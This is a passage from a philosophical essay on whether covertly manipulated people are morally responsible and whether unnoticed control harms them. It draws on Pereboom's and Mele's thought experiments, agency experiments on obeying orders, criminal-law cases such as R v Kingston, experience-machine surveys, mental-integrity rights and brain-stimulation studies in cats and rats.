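Fischer does something similar with Ernie. He imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceived him by accident when their contraception failed. That would plainly make no difference to Ernie's responsibility for what he does 30 years later, and neither would it matter if they had wanted a baby, or had even timed the conception because they believed it would lead him to do it. Fischer sees no reason why replacing them with Diana should change the verdict. He admits that someone who starts with Diana will reach the opposite conclusion, and calls the result a stalemate.

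Pereboom replies that people ordinarily judge Plum responsible because they don't have the hidden causes in mind. He proposes paying equal attention to Plum's normal abilities and to the causes of his decision, and when he does this, he still finds Plum not responsible. But a reader with the opposite intuition has not made an obvious mistake.

This reply is least convincing when the change happens overnight to an adult. Another of Mele's characters, Sally, is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, who enjoys killing and deliberately rid himself of any reservations about cruelty. Sally wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, but she sees no good reason not to and kills him that afternoon. In later work, Frankfurt held that where a person's motives come from does not affect how freely she acts, which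 commits him to saying that Sally is responsible. Most readers will find it hard to blame her as much as they blame Chuck.

Defenders of the reply point to real people whose values change suddenly, such as new parents and religious converts. We still blame a convert for cruelty even if he did not foresee his conversion. But converts usually have experiences they can think about and respond to, whereas Sally was asleep.

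Other versions try to soften the verdict. McKenna has suggested that someone like Sally is fully responsible for the killing but, unlike Chuck, not for the character that led to it. Others say that she is less responsible. Fischer has argued that the manipulated Plum is morally responsible but not blameworthy. Pereboom objects that, in the sense of responsibility at issue, being responsible for an act one knows to be wrong just is deserving blame for it. In practice, Fischer's view would still spare the controlled person blame, which is most of what she would want from an excuse.

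### Looking for a relevant difference

Defenders of the other main reply agree that the manipulated person is not responsible but deny that she is like everyone else. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible action must come from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Roughly, the process that leads her to act must allow her to recognise good reasons for acting differently and sometimes act on them, and it must be her own. Whether it is her own depends on her history, so two people with identical minds today can differ in responsibility.

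Mele also appeals to the person's history. On views like his, manipulation excuses a person because it bypasses her ability to evaluate and revise her own values. This fits Sally's case well, since the psychologists changed her values without giving her a chance to respond. If they had argued with her for a year instead, she could have answered them.

Bypassing does not give us a reason to excuse Ernie, however, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass, and they then developed in the usual way. Someone who takes this view must either hold Ernie responsible or find another reason to excuse him. Pereboom's side generally responds by accepting whatever condition the other side proposes and inventing a new victim who meets it.

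Some philosophers think the manipulator makes the difference, because Plum and Ernie, unlike ordinary people, carry out somebody else's plan. De Marco and Cyr test this idea with the case of Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm gives her the same murderous values overnight. If people were excused only when a manipulator had changed them, Natalie would be to blame for the killing that followed and Sally would not, although the same change happened inside both of them. De Marco argues elsewhere that such cases give supporters of the bypassing view no reason to abandon it.

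In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff goes further and argues that Plum does not act intentionally in the first case, because the manipulation makes the causal process the wrong kind to count as his exercise of agency. Bill's fall from the tree shows why it matters how a wish causes a movement. But Plum deliberates, forms a plan and carries it out, so it is harder to deny that he acts intentionally than to deny that Bill fired on purpose.

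The intuition about manipulation also holds when the person's choice is not determined. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who, like Sally, has had her values replaced by someone else. Until she decides, it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first, and many people would still hesitate to blame her. This suggests that something about the manipulation excuses her, and that we can excuse controlled people without deciding whether everyone's choices are determined.

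For interference in adult life, the bypassing view seems the most plausible of these. On this view, the official is excused if the implanted contempt displaced values that would have stopped her and she had no chance to examine it. The excuse should weaken if she keeps the contempt for years while tenants, colleagues and her own memories give her reasons to question it. But she would judge those reasons partly by the implanted values, so holding those values for a long time is not enough to make them her own.

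### What other people judge

These arguments depend on how people react to the stories, and philosophers' reactions may be unusual. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2012), Chandra Sripada asked people how free a manipulated agent was, whether the manipulation had damaged his psychological capacities, and whether he lacked ultimate control over his actions. In Sripada's statistical modelling, the perceived damage explained the judgement that he was unfree, but the perceived lack of ultimate control did not.

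This counts against Pereboom's explanation of the intuition. It also suggests that readers don't fully accept the stipulation that Plum's abilities are intact. They may assume that a person cannot think clearly after scientists have tampered with his brain, and excuse Plum for that reason. But the method shows how people's judgements correlate, which is weaker evidence of cause than changing the story would provide.

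In *Manipulating Morality* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw report five studies using stories in which a third party created a situation that pushed someone towards a wrong act. Participants assigned less blame to the person who acted only when the third party had intended exactly what that person did. They did so because they saw the third party as controlling that person, not because they were simply shifting blame to the third party or thought the situation left the person fewer options.

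They may have been wrong to blame the person less. If she faced the same pressure and had the same options either way, a stranger's hidden intention did not change how she decided. Fischer makes the same point when he says John and Mary's hopes for Ernie are irrelevant.

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments to find out which features of manipulation affect how people judge the manipulated agent. They confirmed that people hold manipulated agents less responsible, and found the largest reduction when the manipulator bypassed the agent's mental states, so that the outcome no longer depended on what the agent thought or wanted. This is close to the philosophers' bypassing view, and it implies that people will readily excuse an official whose hand was moved by a machine, but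 will be less ready to excuse one whose choice the machine only influenced.

The readers of all these stories knew about the manipulator, so the studies don't show how people would judge someone whose controller nobody had discovered, or how the controlled person would judge herself. She would presumably blame herself as she would for any other decision.

### Orders to harm

Orders are a useful test of whether a weaker feeling of agency should count as an excuse. However, unlike someone controlled without her knowledge, a person following orders knows who wants her to act.

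In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues tested female students in pairs who took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent pressed one of two keys on each trial. One key earned her a small sum (five pence in the first experiment) and either took the same amount from the victim or gave the victim a painful shock. The other key neither earned her money nor harmed the victim. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the experimenter looked away. In the other, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. A tone followed each press, and the agent estimated the delay between them.

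In the first experiment, with 58 women, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders. In the second, which had 20 women and used only shocks, the averages were 366 and about 425 milliseconds. Binding was therefore weaker under orders, and estimates under orders did not differ reliably from those made when the experimenter pressed the agent's finger down. Participants in the second experiment also rated how responsible they had felt in each condition.

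| What the participant did | Average felt responsibility (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Freely chose whether to give a shock | 87 |
| Pressed a key that produced only a tone | 56 |
| Followed orders to give or withhold a shock | 35 |
| Had her finger pressed down by the experimenter | 18 |

The researchers suggest that "only obeying orders" may describe a real change in experience as well as an attempt to avoid blame. Several details weaken the evidence. Participants always made their free choices before they received orders, so that they wouldn't copy the orders, but this means a general drift in their time estimates could have contributed to the result. Binding is also a doubtful measure of agency. Participants gave their ratings at the end of the session, knowing that we normally blame those who give orders, so they may have been expressing a moral opinion. The effect of orders on time estimates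 was not specific to doing harm, since it made no reliable difference whether participants gave a shock or withheld one.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, found a similar drop in felt control among 27 people in China. In the coercive condition, a red frame on a computer screen meant they had to shock a stranger, and refusing would have ended the experiment. The stranger was an assistant who received no shocks, and the researchers excluded participants who had suspected this. People felt less control in this condition than when they chose freely, whether a pleasant or an unpleasant sound followed. But orders appeared on only half the coercive trials, and people rated their control once per block, so the ratings don't isolate how much control they felt when following an order.

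Orders may also affect people differently. A later brain-imaging study, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, by Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), suggests that activity in the middle of the frontal lobes may help some people keep a sense of accountability under coercion.

A woman who gives a shock on orders knows what the key does, presses it herself and can refuse. Any excuse she has comes from the consequences she would have faced for refusing, which in these experiments would have been minor. Caspar and colleagues write that their finding does not legitimise the defence of obeying orders that Nazi defendants offered at Nuremberg, because society can still expect people to resist evil.

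Treating a weak feeling of agency as an excuse would also have strange results. In the first experiment, harmful outcomes reduced binding more in women who scored higher on empathy, so we would have to excuse kind people more than callous ones for the same shock. The researchers also mention that soldiers and doctors learn to distance themselves emotionally from unpleasant things they have to do. If that distance were an excuse, torturers would become less guilty as they got used to torturing people.

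### What the law counts as an act

Criminal law mostly ignores the feeling of agency and asks whether the person acted voluntarily and with what intention. Haggard, quoted in Discover Magazine's *Milgram Revisited*, gives the standard contrast between voluntary acts, for which the law holds people responsible, and a sneeze or a muscle spasm. The Model Penal Code, a template on which many US states have drawn, states the rule in section 2.01. Guilt requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was able to do. The section lists four things that are not voluntary acts:

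- a reflex or convulsion;
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep;
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion;
- any other movement that is not "a product of the effort or determination of the actor", whether conscious or habitual.

English law reaches similar results through the defence of automatism, but applies it narrowly. In a case the Court of Appeal considered in 1993, a lorry driver had drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. His expert witness said that monotony had put him into a state of "driving without awareness". The court held that automatism requires a total loss of voluntary control. The driver had kept partial control, so the defence was not available to him.

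These rules clearly protect the official whose hand a machine moved. If someone falsified what she saw, her defense would be that she was mistaken and so did not intend to evict anyone. But if someone biased her choice or implanted her motive, she still acted voluntarily and with a guilty intention, which is normally all the prosecution has to prove.

In *R v Kingston* (1994), the House of Lords considered a case resembling an implanted motive. Kingston had sexually abused a boy. According to the defence, a man who wanted to blackmail Kingston had secretly drugged him beforehand, and the drug had removed the restraint that normally kept him from acting on his existing sexual desire for boys. The court upheld his conviction because an intention formed under the influence of a drug is still an intention. By that reasoning, the official would be guilty even if she could prove that somebody had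 secretly weakened her conscience.

The Model Penal Code's rule on hypnosis is far more generous. Its drafters thought that a hypnotised person was too dependent and helpless to be responsible. The experiments give little support for such a broad exclusion, since a posthypnotic suggestion seems no stronger than an ordinary request. Some hypnotised people feel that their movements are involuntary, but the official whose contempt was implanted has at least as good a claim to an excuse, and the code does not mention anyone like her.

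In the best-known criminal case about hypnosis, Palle Hardrup shot two bank employees dead during a robbery in Copenhagen in March 1951. He first said he had acted alone, to raise money for a political cause, but later accused Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, whom he had met in prison, of controlling him. The psychiatrist Paul Reiter examined Hardrup at length and concluded that Nielsen had used hypnosis to gain power over him. In 1954, a court sent Hardrup to a psychiatric institution. It sentenced Nielsen, who had not been at the bank, to life in prison for planning the crimes and inciting Hardrup to commit them.

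The case does not prove that hypnosis can make someone kill. Nielsen had years of close contact with Hardrup, and the court found that hypnosis was only one of several ways he influenced Hardrup. Ordinary persuasion of a vulnerable man could explain much of what happened. Hardrup also had a strong reason to blame someone else.

### When the defendant says "I chose it"

If Hardrup's later account was true, he had at first taken sole responsibility for a crime that someone else had led him to commit. An official whose choice or motive someone had altered would do the same, and she would be telling the truth as far as she knew, because she did choose. We would expect the same statement from her with or without interference, so it gives a court almost no evidence about whether interference occurred.

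Evidence that the device was on is also not enough to show that it caused a particular decision. Suppose an implant affects the official about as much as stimulation seemed to affect choices in Lawson's experiment, so that she signs 60 of every 100 eviction orders with it on and 49 with it off. If it never stops her from signing an order she would otherwise have signed, it made the difference in 11 of the 60, or 18%, but nobody can tell which 11. If she would sign only 5 with it off, it made the difference in 55 of the 60, or 92%. A civil court could reasonably find that the implant probably caused a particular eviction in the second case but not in the first.

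Besides testing the implant, a court could look at how the official behaved before anyone could have interfered with her. A sudden change like Sally's would be suspicious, especially if someone else stood to gain. Courts also need such evidence because anyone can falsely claim that a hidden controller made her act. English courts already expect a defendant who pleads automatism to produce some evidence, usually medical, before the prosecution has to disprove it. The rule is a sensible protection against invented excuses, but it relies on the defendant to raise the issue, and a person who noticed no interference has no reason to.

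### The controller's responsibility

Someone who secretly moves another person's hand has performed the action herself, using that person as a tool, and the law has long recognised this. Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a person who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit a crime is guilty of it if she has the state of mind that the crime requires. But as *R v Kingston* shows, the law may not count the controlled person as innocent if that person acted voluntarily and with a guilty intention. Prosecutors would then have to treat the controller as an accomplice.

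A controller and the person she controls can both be to blame. A man who hires a killer can be fully responsible for the murder without reducing the killer's responsibility. How much blame the controlled person keeps depends on how the interference affected her, while the controller's blame depends on what the controller intended, knew or should have foreseen. Black is guilty of a wicked plan, but he did not cause what Jones did, because he never stepped in. An engineer who carelessly leaves an implant on a setting that makes patients aggressive could be responsible for the harm they do, even though she had no plan.

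Caspar and colleagues suggest that the law could pay more attention to people who give orders and less to those who obey them. The case for this is stronger when the control is secret. A person who does not know she is being controlled cannot question, report or refuse the control, as she could an order, so only the controller can choose to stop.

The controller also seems to have no right to blame the person she controlled. The philosopher Patrick Todd, whose argument De Marco and Cyr summarise, imagines that God designed a deterministic world knowing that Ernie would commit a murder in it. It would be outrageous for God to blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy, so nobody can rightly blame him. His critics answer that God's part in the murder is enough to explain why God's blame would be outrageous, and that Ernie's neighbours might still be entitled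 to blame him. If they are right, the evicted family might be entitled to condemn the official even though it would be hypocritical for the controller to do so.

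## Is a person harmed by control they never notice?

An official who evicts a family because someone secretly altered her motives may be a victim along with the family. She may not seem harmed, though, if she never finds out and says that she feels free.

"I feel free" is weak evidence that nobody is controlling the speaker. Fornia's patients kept saying "OK" while a current held their hands still, and a person whose choice is biased may have nothing to notice. The statement is much better evidence that the speaker isn't suffering from a feeling of being controlled, because it describes her experience, not its causes. She has probably been spared the distress of King's patient, who felt an anger she did not want and begged the doctor to keep her from acting on it.

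A person controlled by an implant may be harmed even if she never complains. To complain about control, she has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to an outside cause and object to it. If the implant disturbs her sleep, she may blame her mattress. If it leads her to turn down a job she would have loved, she will never know what she missed. If it makes her placid or grateful, she may not want to complain about anything. She could therefore sincerely have no complaint whether the implant harmed her or did nothing.

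### A steered year

Suppose Nora has an implant for epilepsy, and for a year a technician secretly uses it to sway her decisions. She gives up a plan to train as a nurse, takes a job at a garden centre, moves to a smaller town and makes friends there. She thinks about each decision, has reasons for it and would make it again. At the end of the year she says she is happy and runs her own life.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and so about whether the technician harmed Nora. According to mental state theories, only how a person's experiences feel to her can directly make her life better or worse (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Experience Machine*). The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. On this view, the technician did not harm Nora if her year felt at least as good as the one she would otherwise have had.

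That comparison allows for harm Nora does not notice. Suppose she rates the steered year 7 out of 10, but would have rated a year of nursing school 8. The technician has then made her life worse, and she cannot tell because she lived only one of the two years. So even a hedonist should not treat her contentment as proof that she is unharmed.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. The legal philosopher Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, distinguishes fulfilling a want from satisfying it. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfied when the person feels content because she believes it has. If Nora wants to make her own decisions, the technician has thwarted that want but left her feeling satisfied.

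Feinberg thinks that thwarting a person's want harms her only if she has a stake in the outcome. This usually requires that the want is stable and deep-rooted, that she can reasonably hope to fulfil it, and that her own efforts can influence the outcome. A football fan who hasn't bet on the match may badly want his team to win, but a defeat does not harm him. Most people probably have this kind of stake in choosing their own career, and much less of one in choosing between two brands of tea. A desire theorist could therefore say that the technician harmed Nora by steering her out of nursing, but not by steering her at the supermarket.

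The account has a problem if the technician also changed what Nora wants. She had hoped for years to become a nurse, and by March she no longer cared. If only her present desires count, the technician thwarted none of them by keeping her out of nursing, and he could avoid harming her at all by also removing her wish to decide for herself.

Feinberg's discussion of death suggests an answer. He imagines an unseen gunman shooting a man in the back of the head. The man feels nothing and does not survive to be disappointed, but the killing defeats the interests he had while he was alive. Similarly, erasing Nora's ambition could defeat an interest she had before. But people also lose ambitions naturally, and nobody thinks that a girl who outgrows wanting to be a ballerina has been harmed. The desire theorist might count only the desires that Nora would have kept if the technician had left her alone.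 Her welfare would then depend on the history of her desires, as some philosophers think responsibility does in the manipulation cases.

On objective accounts, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, usually including friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Nora has real friends, but she is badly mistaken about why she lives as she does. She has kept most of her autonomy if that means thinking about her choices and acting on reasons she accepts, but she has lost a great deal of it if it also requires that nobody else is secretly settling those choices. Since autonomy is only one of several goods, on an objective account she can be worse off in this respect and still better off overall, if the steering also brought her friends and better health.

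Feinberg gives a reason to doubt such accounts. He argues that good character, though worth having, is good *for* a person only if she has a stake in it, so a contented scoundrel is a bad person but is not worse off for it. Someone could argue likewise that Nora is not harmed by lacking autonomy if she is content without it. But this reply would again let the technician avoid harming her by removing her wish for autonomy, which is a strong reason to think that more than her present wants matters.

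### The experience machine and the betrayed man

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to show that people care about more than their experiences. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would not remember entering it, so you would believe everything was real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for the rest of your life. He expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have taken that refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism.

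The argument moves from what people care about to what is good for them, and that step needs support because people might value something that does them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument in its best form as an inference to the best explanation, in which so many people care about reality for its own sake because living in touch with it is good for them. This inference fails if something else better explains their refusal.

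The machine also takes away much more than the technician does. Nora's friends, job and town are real, and she is mistaken only about how she came to have them. A closer comparison is a man in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "Death". His friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face, so he never suffers from it. Nagel thinks this is still a misfortune for him. Finding out would make the man unhappy because betrayal is bad, and it would be odd to say that betrayal is bad only because finding out makes people unhappy.

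Someone who believes that only experience counts can reply that we are judging the friends' bad behaviour and confusing it with harm to the man. We may also find it hard to imagine that he will never find out, or that friends who despise him will treat him just as well as friends who don't. He would be unhappy if he did find out, but people can be upset by things that did not make their own lives worse, such as a stranger's death. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that a classical utilitarian would accept that an unfulfilled desire does not harm a person who will never know it went unfulfilled.

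This reply is consistent, and no example can refute it for someone willing to accept its implications. But one implication is that Nagel's man has lost nothing, even if he cared about his friends' loyalty more than anything else. It is easier to believe that he was wrong about how his life was going.

People's intuitions about such cases aren't stable. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports asking people without philosophical training whether an event can make their life worse if they never feel its effects. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their back that never affects them.

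### What people say about the machine

Survey results vary widely with how researchers describe the choice. Weijers gave students Nozick's version and found that 84% preferred reality. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives and being offered the chance to unplug. He told some students nothing about their real life, told others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and told others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

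Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and had been much happier in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presents more recent surveys in which American adults considered entering a machine themselves. In one version, all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

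| Study | Choice | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a millionaire's life | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, who is happier in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland | For Boris, who is equally happy in both | 90% |
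| Weijers | Enter a machine or stay in reality | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 32% |

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People refuse to enter the machine because they think they are outside it, and many refuse to leave once they imagine being inside. De Brigard still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But his groups had only 24 students each, and leaving the machine might have meant losing everyone they knew. The 2018 surveys suggest that such a loss matters a great deal, since the share of people who would stay in reality fell by 26 percentage points when their family and friends were no longer there.

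Rowland has a different explanation. People may think that contact with reality is good for them but that happiness is better, so they will give up reality only if they gain enough happiness. This fits both De Brigard's results, in which far more people wanted to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison, and the 90% who chose reality for Boris when he would lose no happiness by it.

The 90% figure also has weaknesses. The 81 participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. A problem that is harder to answer is that both lives were equally happy, so participants gave up no happiness by choosing reality. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that reality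 matters should still choose it, so her choice does not show that she thinks it matters much.

None of these surveys asked about a person like Nora, but two results concern similar cases. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine. The pill changes how people feel, but they remain in the real world, as Nora does.

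The other result concerns autonomy. In an earlier version of his survey, Weijers wrote that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of participants thought Boris should choose it. When he changed the wording so that people only *felt* as if they made autonomous decisions, 55% did. The surveys used different students a year apart, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If the loss of real autonomy put people off, the effect was too small for these surveys to detect. But the machine also offered Boris a much happier life, which may have outweighed everything else.

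### Wrong without harm

Even if Nora is no worse off, the technician may have wronged her. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) imagine an intruder who creeps into a bedroom and injects a sleeping woman with a tiny amount of sterile salt water, which has no noticeable effect. He seems to have wronged her, and more seriously than if he had only walked in and out. They suggest this is because the injection infringes her right to bodily integrity, a right against significant interference with her body without her consent.

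The philosopher Arthur Ripstein describes a stranger who lets himself into a man's house while the man is at work, naps in his bed and leaves without doing any damage. The owner never learns of it. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, which makes it hard to justify a law against this nap. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues for replacing it with a principle of sovereignty, which protects each person's independence. He takes the idea from Mill, who wrote that the individual is sovereign over "his own body and mind".

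By Feinberg's definition, however, the napper does harm the owner. Feinberg defines harm as the invasion of an interest, and he thinks a trespasser who takes one unseen step inside a gate invades the landowner's interest in having the land to himself. He gives secret adultery as another example of an invasion that the victim may never discover. He admits, though, that one can doubt whether it is rational to have such interests.

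Feinberg and Ripstein disagree partly about how to use the word "harm", since both can say that the stranger did something to the owner that he had no right to do. Feinberg adds that even when the harm seems trivial, interfering with someone's autonomy may seriously wrong her. The case against the technician is therefore stronger if we call what he did a wrong. We then need to show only that Nora's decisions were not his to make, whereas to show that he harmed her, we would need to defend a theory of welfare or know how her year would otherwise have gone.

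### A right to mental integrity

The law protects the mind less thoroughly than the body. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation. Douglas and Forsberg report that Bublitz and Merkel's examples of such manipulation include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, an online shop that uses subliminal images, and someone who covertly alters a person's brain activity through an implanted electrode. The last example is almost exactly what the technician does to Nora.

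Douglas and Forsberg call the core of this proposal a right to mental integrity, and test it with two cases. In the first, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, the customer looks wheezy, and she slips him an equally mild asthma drug. The two drugs interfere with his body about equally, but giving him the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a further way. If so, there may be a separate duty not to interfere with people's minds.

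The comparison gives the proposal some support, but other things could explain the intuition. People may be warier of psychiatric drugs than of asthma drugs. A drug that changes mood could also do more damage, because it may affect the customer's decisions over the next few hours, such as whether to drive or to quarrel with his boss. Douglas and Forsberg don't claim that the case for a legal right succeeds. They also object that Bublitz and Merkel infer too quickly that people have a right against states invading their minds from the claim that states must not do so. Perhaps states must not do so simply because allowing it would do more harm than good.

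The right would also need limits, because people change each other's minds all the time. Douglas and Forsberg suggest that both the size of an effect and how someone produces it may matter. Waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs move does not infringe her bodily integrity, because the effect is too slight. Spiking her drink to make her retch would infringe it, but telling her a disgusting story that makes her retch does not. Similarly, a good argument that persuaded Nora to give up nursing would change her mind greatly but would probably not infringe her mental integrity. The technician produced the same change through an implant, without giving her anything to consider or reject.

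In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers devices that measure or influence the nervous system, including implants like Nora's. According to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), it is non-binding guidance that promotes freedom of thought, meaning that people should keep control over their mind and body. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it, and that their consent must be free and informed.

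The Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO have published a guide to the Recommendation's main provisions. Under paragraph 75, states are to ensure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform. Other paragraphs cover manipulation by consumer devices, nudging, and marketing to people while they sleep. A separate right to mental integrity appears in neither the guide nor Inside Privacy's summary, but the provisions they describe would give much of the same protection. The technician would clearly breach the Recommendation, because Nora cannot give informed consent to something she doesn't know about.

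### Consent, benefit and discovery

Control a person does not notice can be acceptable if she agreed to it beforehand. Suppose a smoker asks her doctor to set an implant to reduce her craving for cigarettes and not to tell her when it is on. She will not notice when it leads her to walk past a tobacconist, but she is carrying out her own plan. Patients in brain stimulation trials likewise agree not to be told whether the stimulation is real.

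Such consent has to cover what the device will do, who will operate it and how the patient can stop it. Stopping is the hardest to guarantee, because a device that changes what she wants might also change whether she wants to stop. If it did, the Recommendation's principle that people can opt out at any time would not help her. It would be safer to agree in advance on a date when the doctor will switch the device off, wait for any effects to fade, and ask her again whether she wants to continue.

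Good results do not adequately replace consent. The barista's customer had a better morning, and a hedonist would say that the barista benefited him. But she chose for him when she could have asked. A doctor who uses an implant to stop an unconscious patient's seizure also acts without consent, but she cannot ask, and she has good reason to think the patient would agree. The technician had a year to ask Nora. If he said nothing because he expected her to refuse, the fact that she benefited does not make his conduct more respectful.

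If Nora finds out, she may be horrified and wonder whether she really likes her job and would have chosen her friends. This distress matters on every account of welfare, so even a hedonist has a reason to object to secret steering. Suppose the steering raises her happiness by half a point on a ten-point scale for 12 months, a gain of 6 points when added up month by month, and discovering it would lower her happiness by 3 points for 6 months, a loss of 18. The technician should then expect to make her life worse if the chance of discovery is more than one in three.

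But Nora's distress does not seem to be the only harm. If it were, whoever told her the truth would be the one who harmed her, and the technician could protect her by hiding his control better. It is more natural to say, with Nagel, that she is distressed because she has learned of something that was already bad for her, or at least wrong. Her distress is also some evidence that she wanted to run her own life all along, though imperfect evidence, because people sometimes start to value a thing only when they learn they have lost it.

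If she doesn't mind when she is told, that doesn't fully settle whether the control harmed her. She may never have cared who chose her job, or the control may have caused her indifference by making her more easy-going. Telling her is still the only way to let her decide which of the year's choices to keep.

### Animals that cannot say

An animal cannot say whether it feels free or controlled, so researchers have to rely on its behaviour. Delgado's experiments with cats show how hard that behaviour can be to interpret. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, he describes how a weak current deep in one part of the brain slowly turned a cat's head clockwise. The cat jerked its head back, the current turned it again, and this went on until the current stopped. With a stronger current, the corrections stopped and the cat rolled over onto its back.

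When Delgado applied 0.6 milliamperes to a point on the left side of a cat's brain, the cat, Nero, bent his right foreleg slightly. The same current had no visible effect while Nero was jumping off a table, but at 1.8 milliamperes his leg bent in mid-air and he landed badly. Another cat reached for a piece of fish while a current raised the paw it was using. It overshot and had to correct its aim several times before it caught the fish.

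These results show that the cats' own movements competed with the ones Delgado produced, and that a strong enough current overcame the cats' movements. It is less clear whether the cats minded. Delgado calls the jerk of the head voluntary, but he also suggests that a reflex against the head's abnormal position helped to counteract the current. People right themselves in the same way when they trip, so the jerk may not show that the cats minded. The cat that stopped correcting its head may still have minded, since the current was now too strong for it to resist. Judging harm by resistance would therefore make the stronger control seem less harmful.

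One cat seemed to accept the control. When a current raised its left hind leg, it shifted its weight to keep its balance while it purred and asked to be petted. But when the experimenters held the leg down, it stopped purring and struggled to get free. Delgado concluded that the current had produced a desire to move, not just a movement. He does not mention whether the cat also struggled when someone held its leg with the current off, as many cats would. If he was right, though, the cat was in something like Nora's position, contentedly doing what someone else had made it want to do.

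Avoidance is better evidence that an animal dislikes something. Delgado's cats learned to turn a wheel that switched off the current at some points in the brain. A cat that does this repeatedly is making an effort to end the stimulation, which is hard to explain unless the stimulation is unpleasant or prevents something the cat wants. A cat that never turns the wheel may be content, but it may also have failed to learn what the wheel does, or the current may have taken away its motive for turning it. A cat also won't turn the wheel to stop a current that is damaging its brain without causing discomfort.

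An animal can also learn to expect control without clearly showing that it dislikes being controlled. Delgado let one monkey press a lever that stimulated another and made it run fast around the cage. The stimulated monkey became restless when a companion approached the lever, and waited in a corner, ready to run. It may have dreaded being made to run, or it may only have been preparing for it.

Rats guided by brain stimulation seem to follow the controller willingly. Talwar and colleagues first steered rats by remote control in 2002, according to *Ratbot navigation using deep brain stimulation in ventral posteromedial nucleus*. They used electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system, to make the rats move forward and to reward correct moves. They made the rats turn by stimulating the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers.

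*Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation* describes how a later group trained rats with the same method. A current in the whisker area on one side of the brain feels to the rat like a touch on its whiskers. The rat learns to treat this touch as a signal to turn, and gets a burst of reward stimulation when it turns the right way. The operator can send these signals from up to 100 metres away. According to *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot*, the rats take one to two weeks to learn the signals and need retraining every few days because the turning gradually fades.

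The rat feels a touch and turns for a reward, much as a dog sits for a biscuit, so the operator is not moving its legs. Unusually, the touch and the reward are both produced inside the rat's brain. The rat notices the touch but presumably does not know that a person is choosing where it goes. Sudo, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023) used no turning signals in *Rattractor*. They tracked nine freely moving rats with a camera and stimulated the reward system to keep them inside an invisible "virtual cage".

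If a rat keeps returning for the stimulation, that is good evidence that it wants the stimulation, some evidence that it enjoys it, and much weaker evidence that being guided is good for it. Researchers have proposed using such rats to search collapsed buildings and find landmines. A rat that runs eagerly across a minefield for its reward cannot weigh the reward against the mines. On a hedonist account, the operator harms the rat if a mine goes off, or if the work leaves it with less pleasure over its life than it would otherwise have had. On a desire account, it also matters what else the rat wanted, such as food, rest or the company of other rats, and whether the reward displaced those things.

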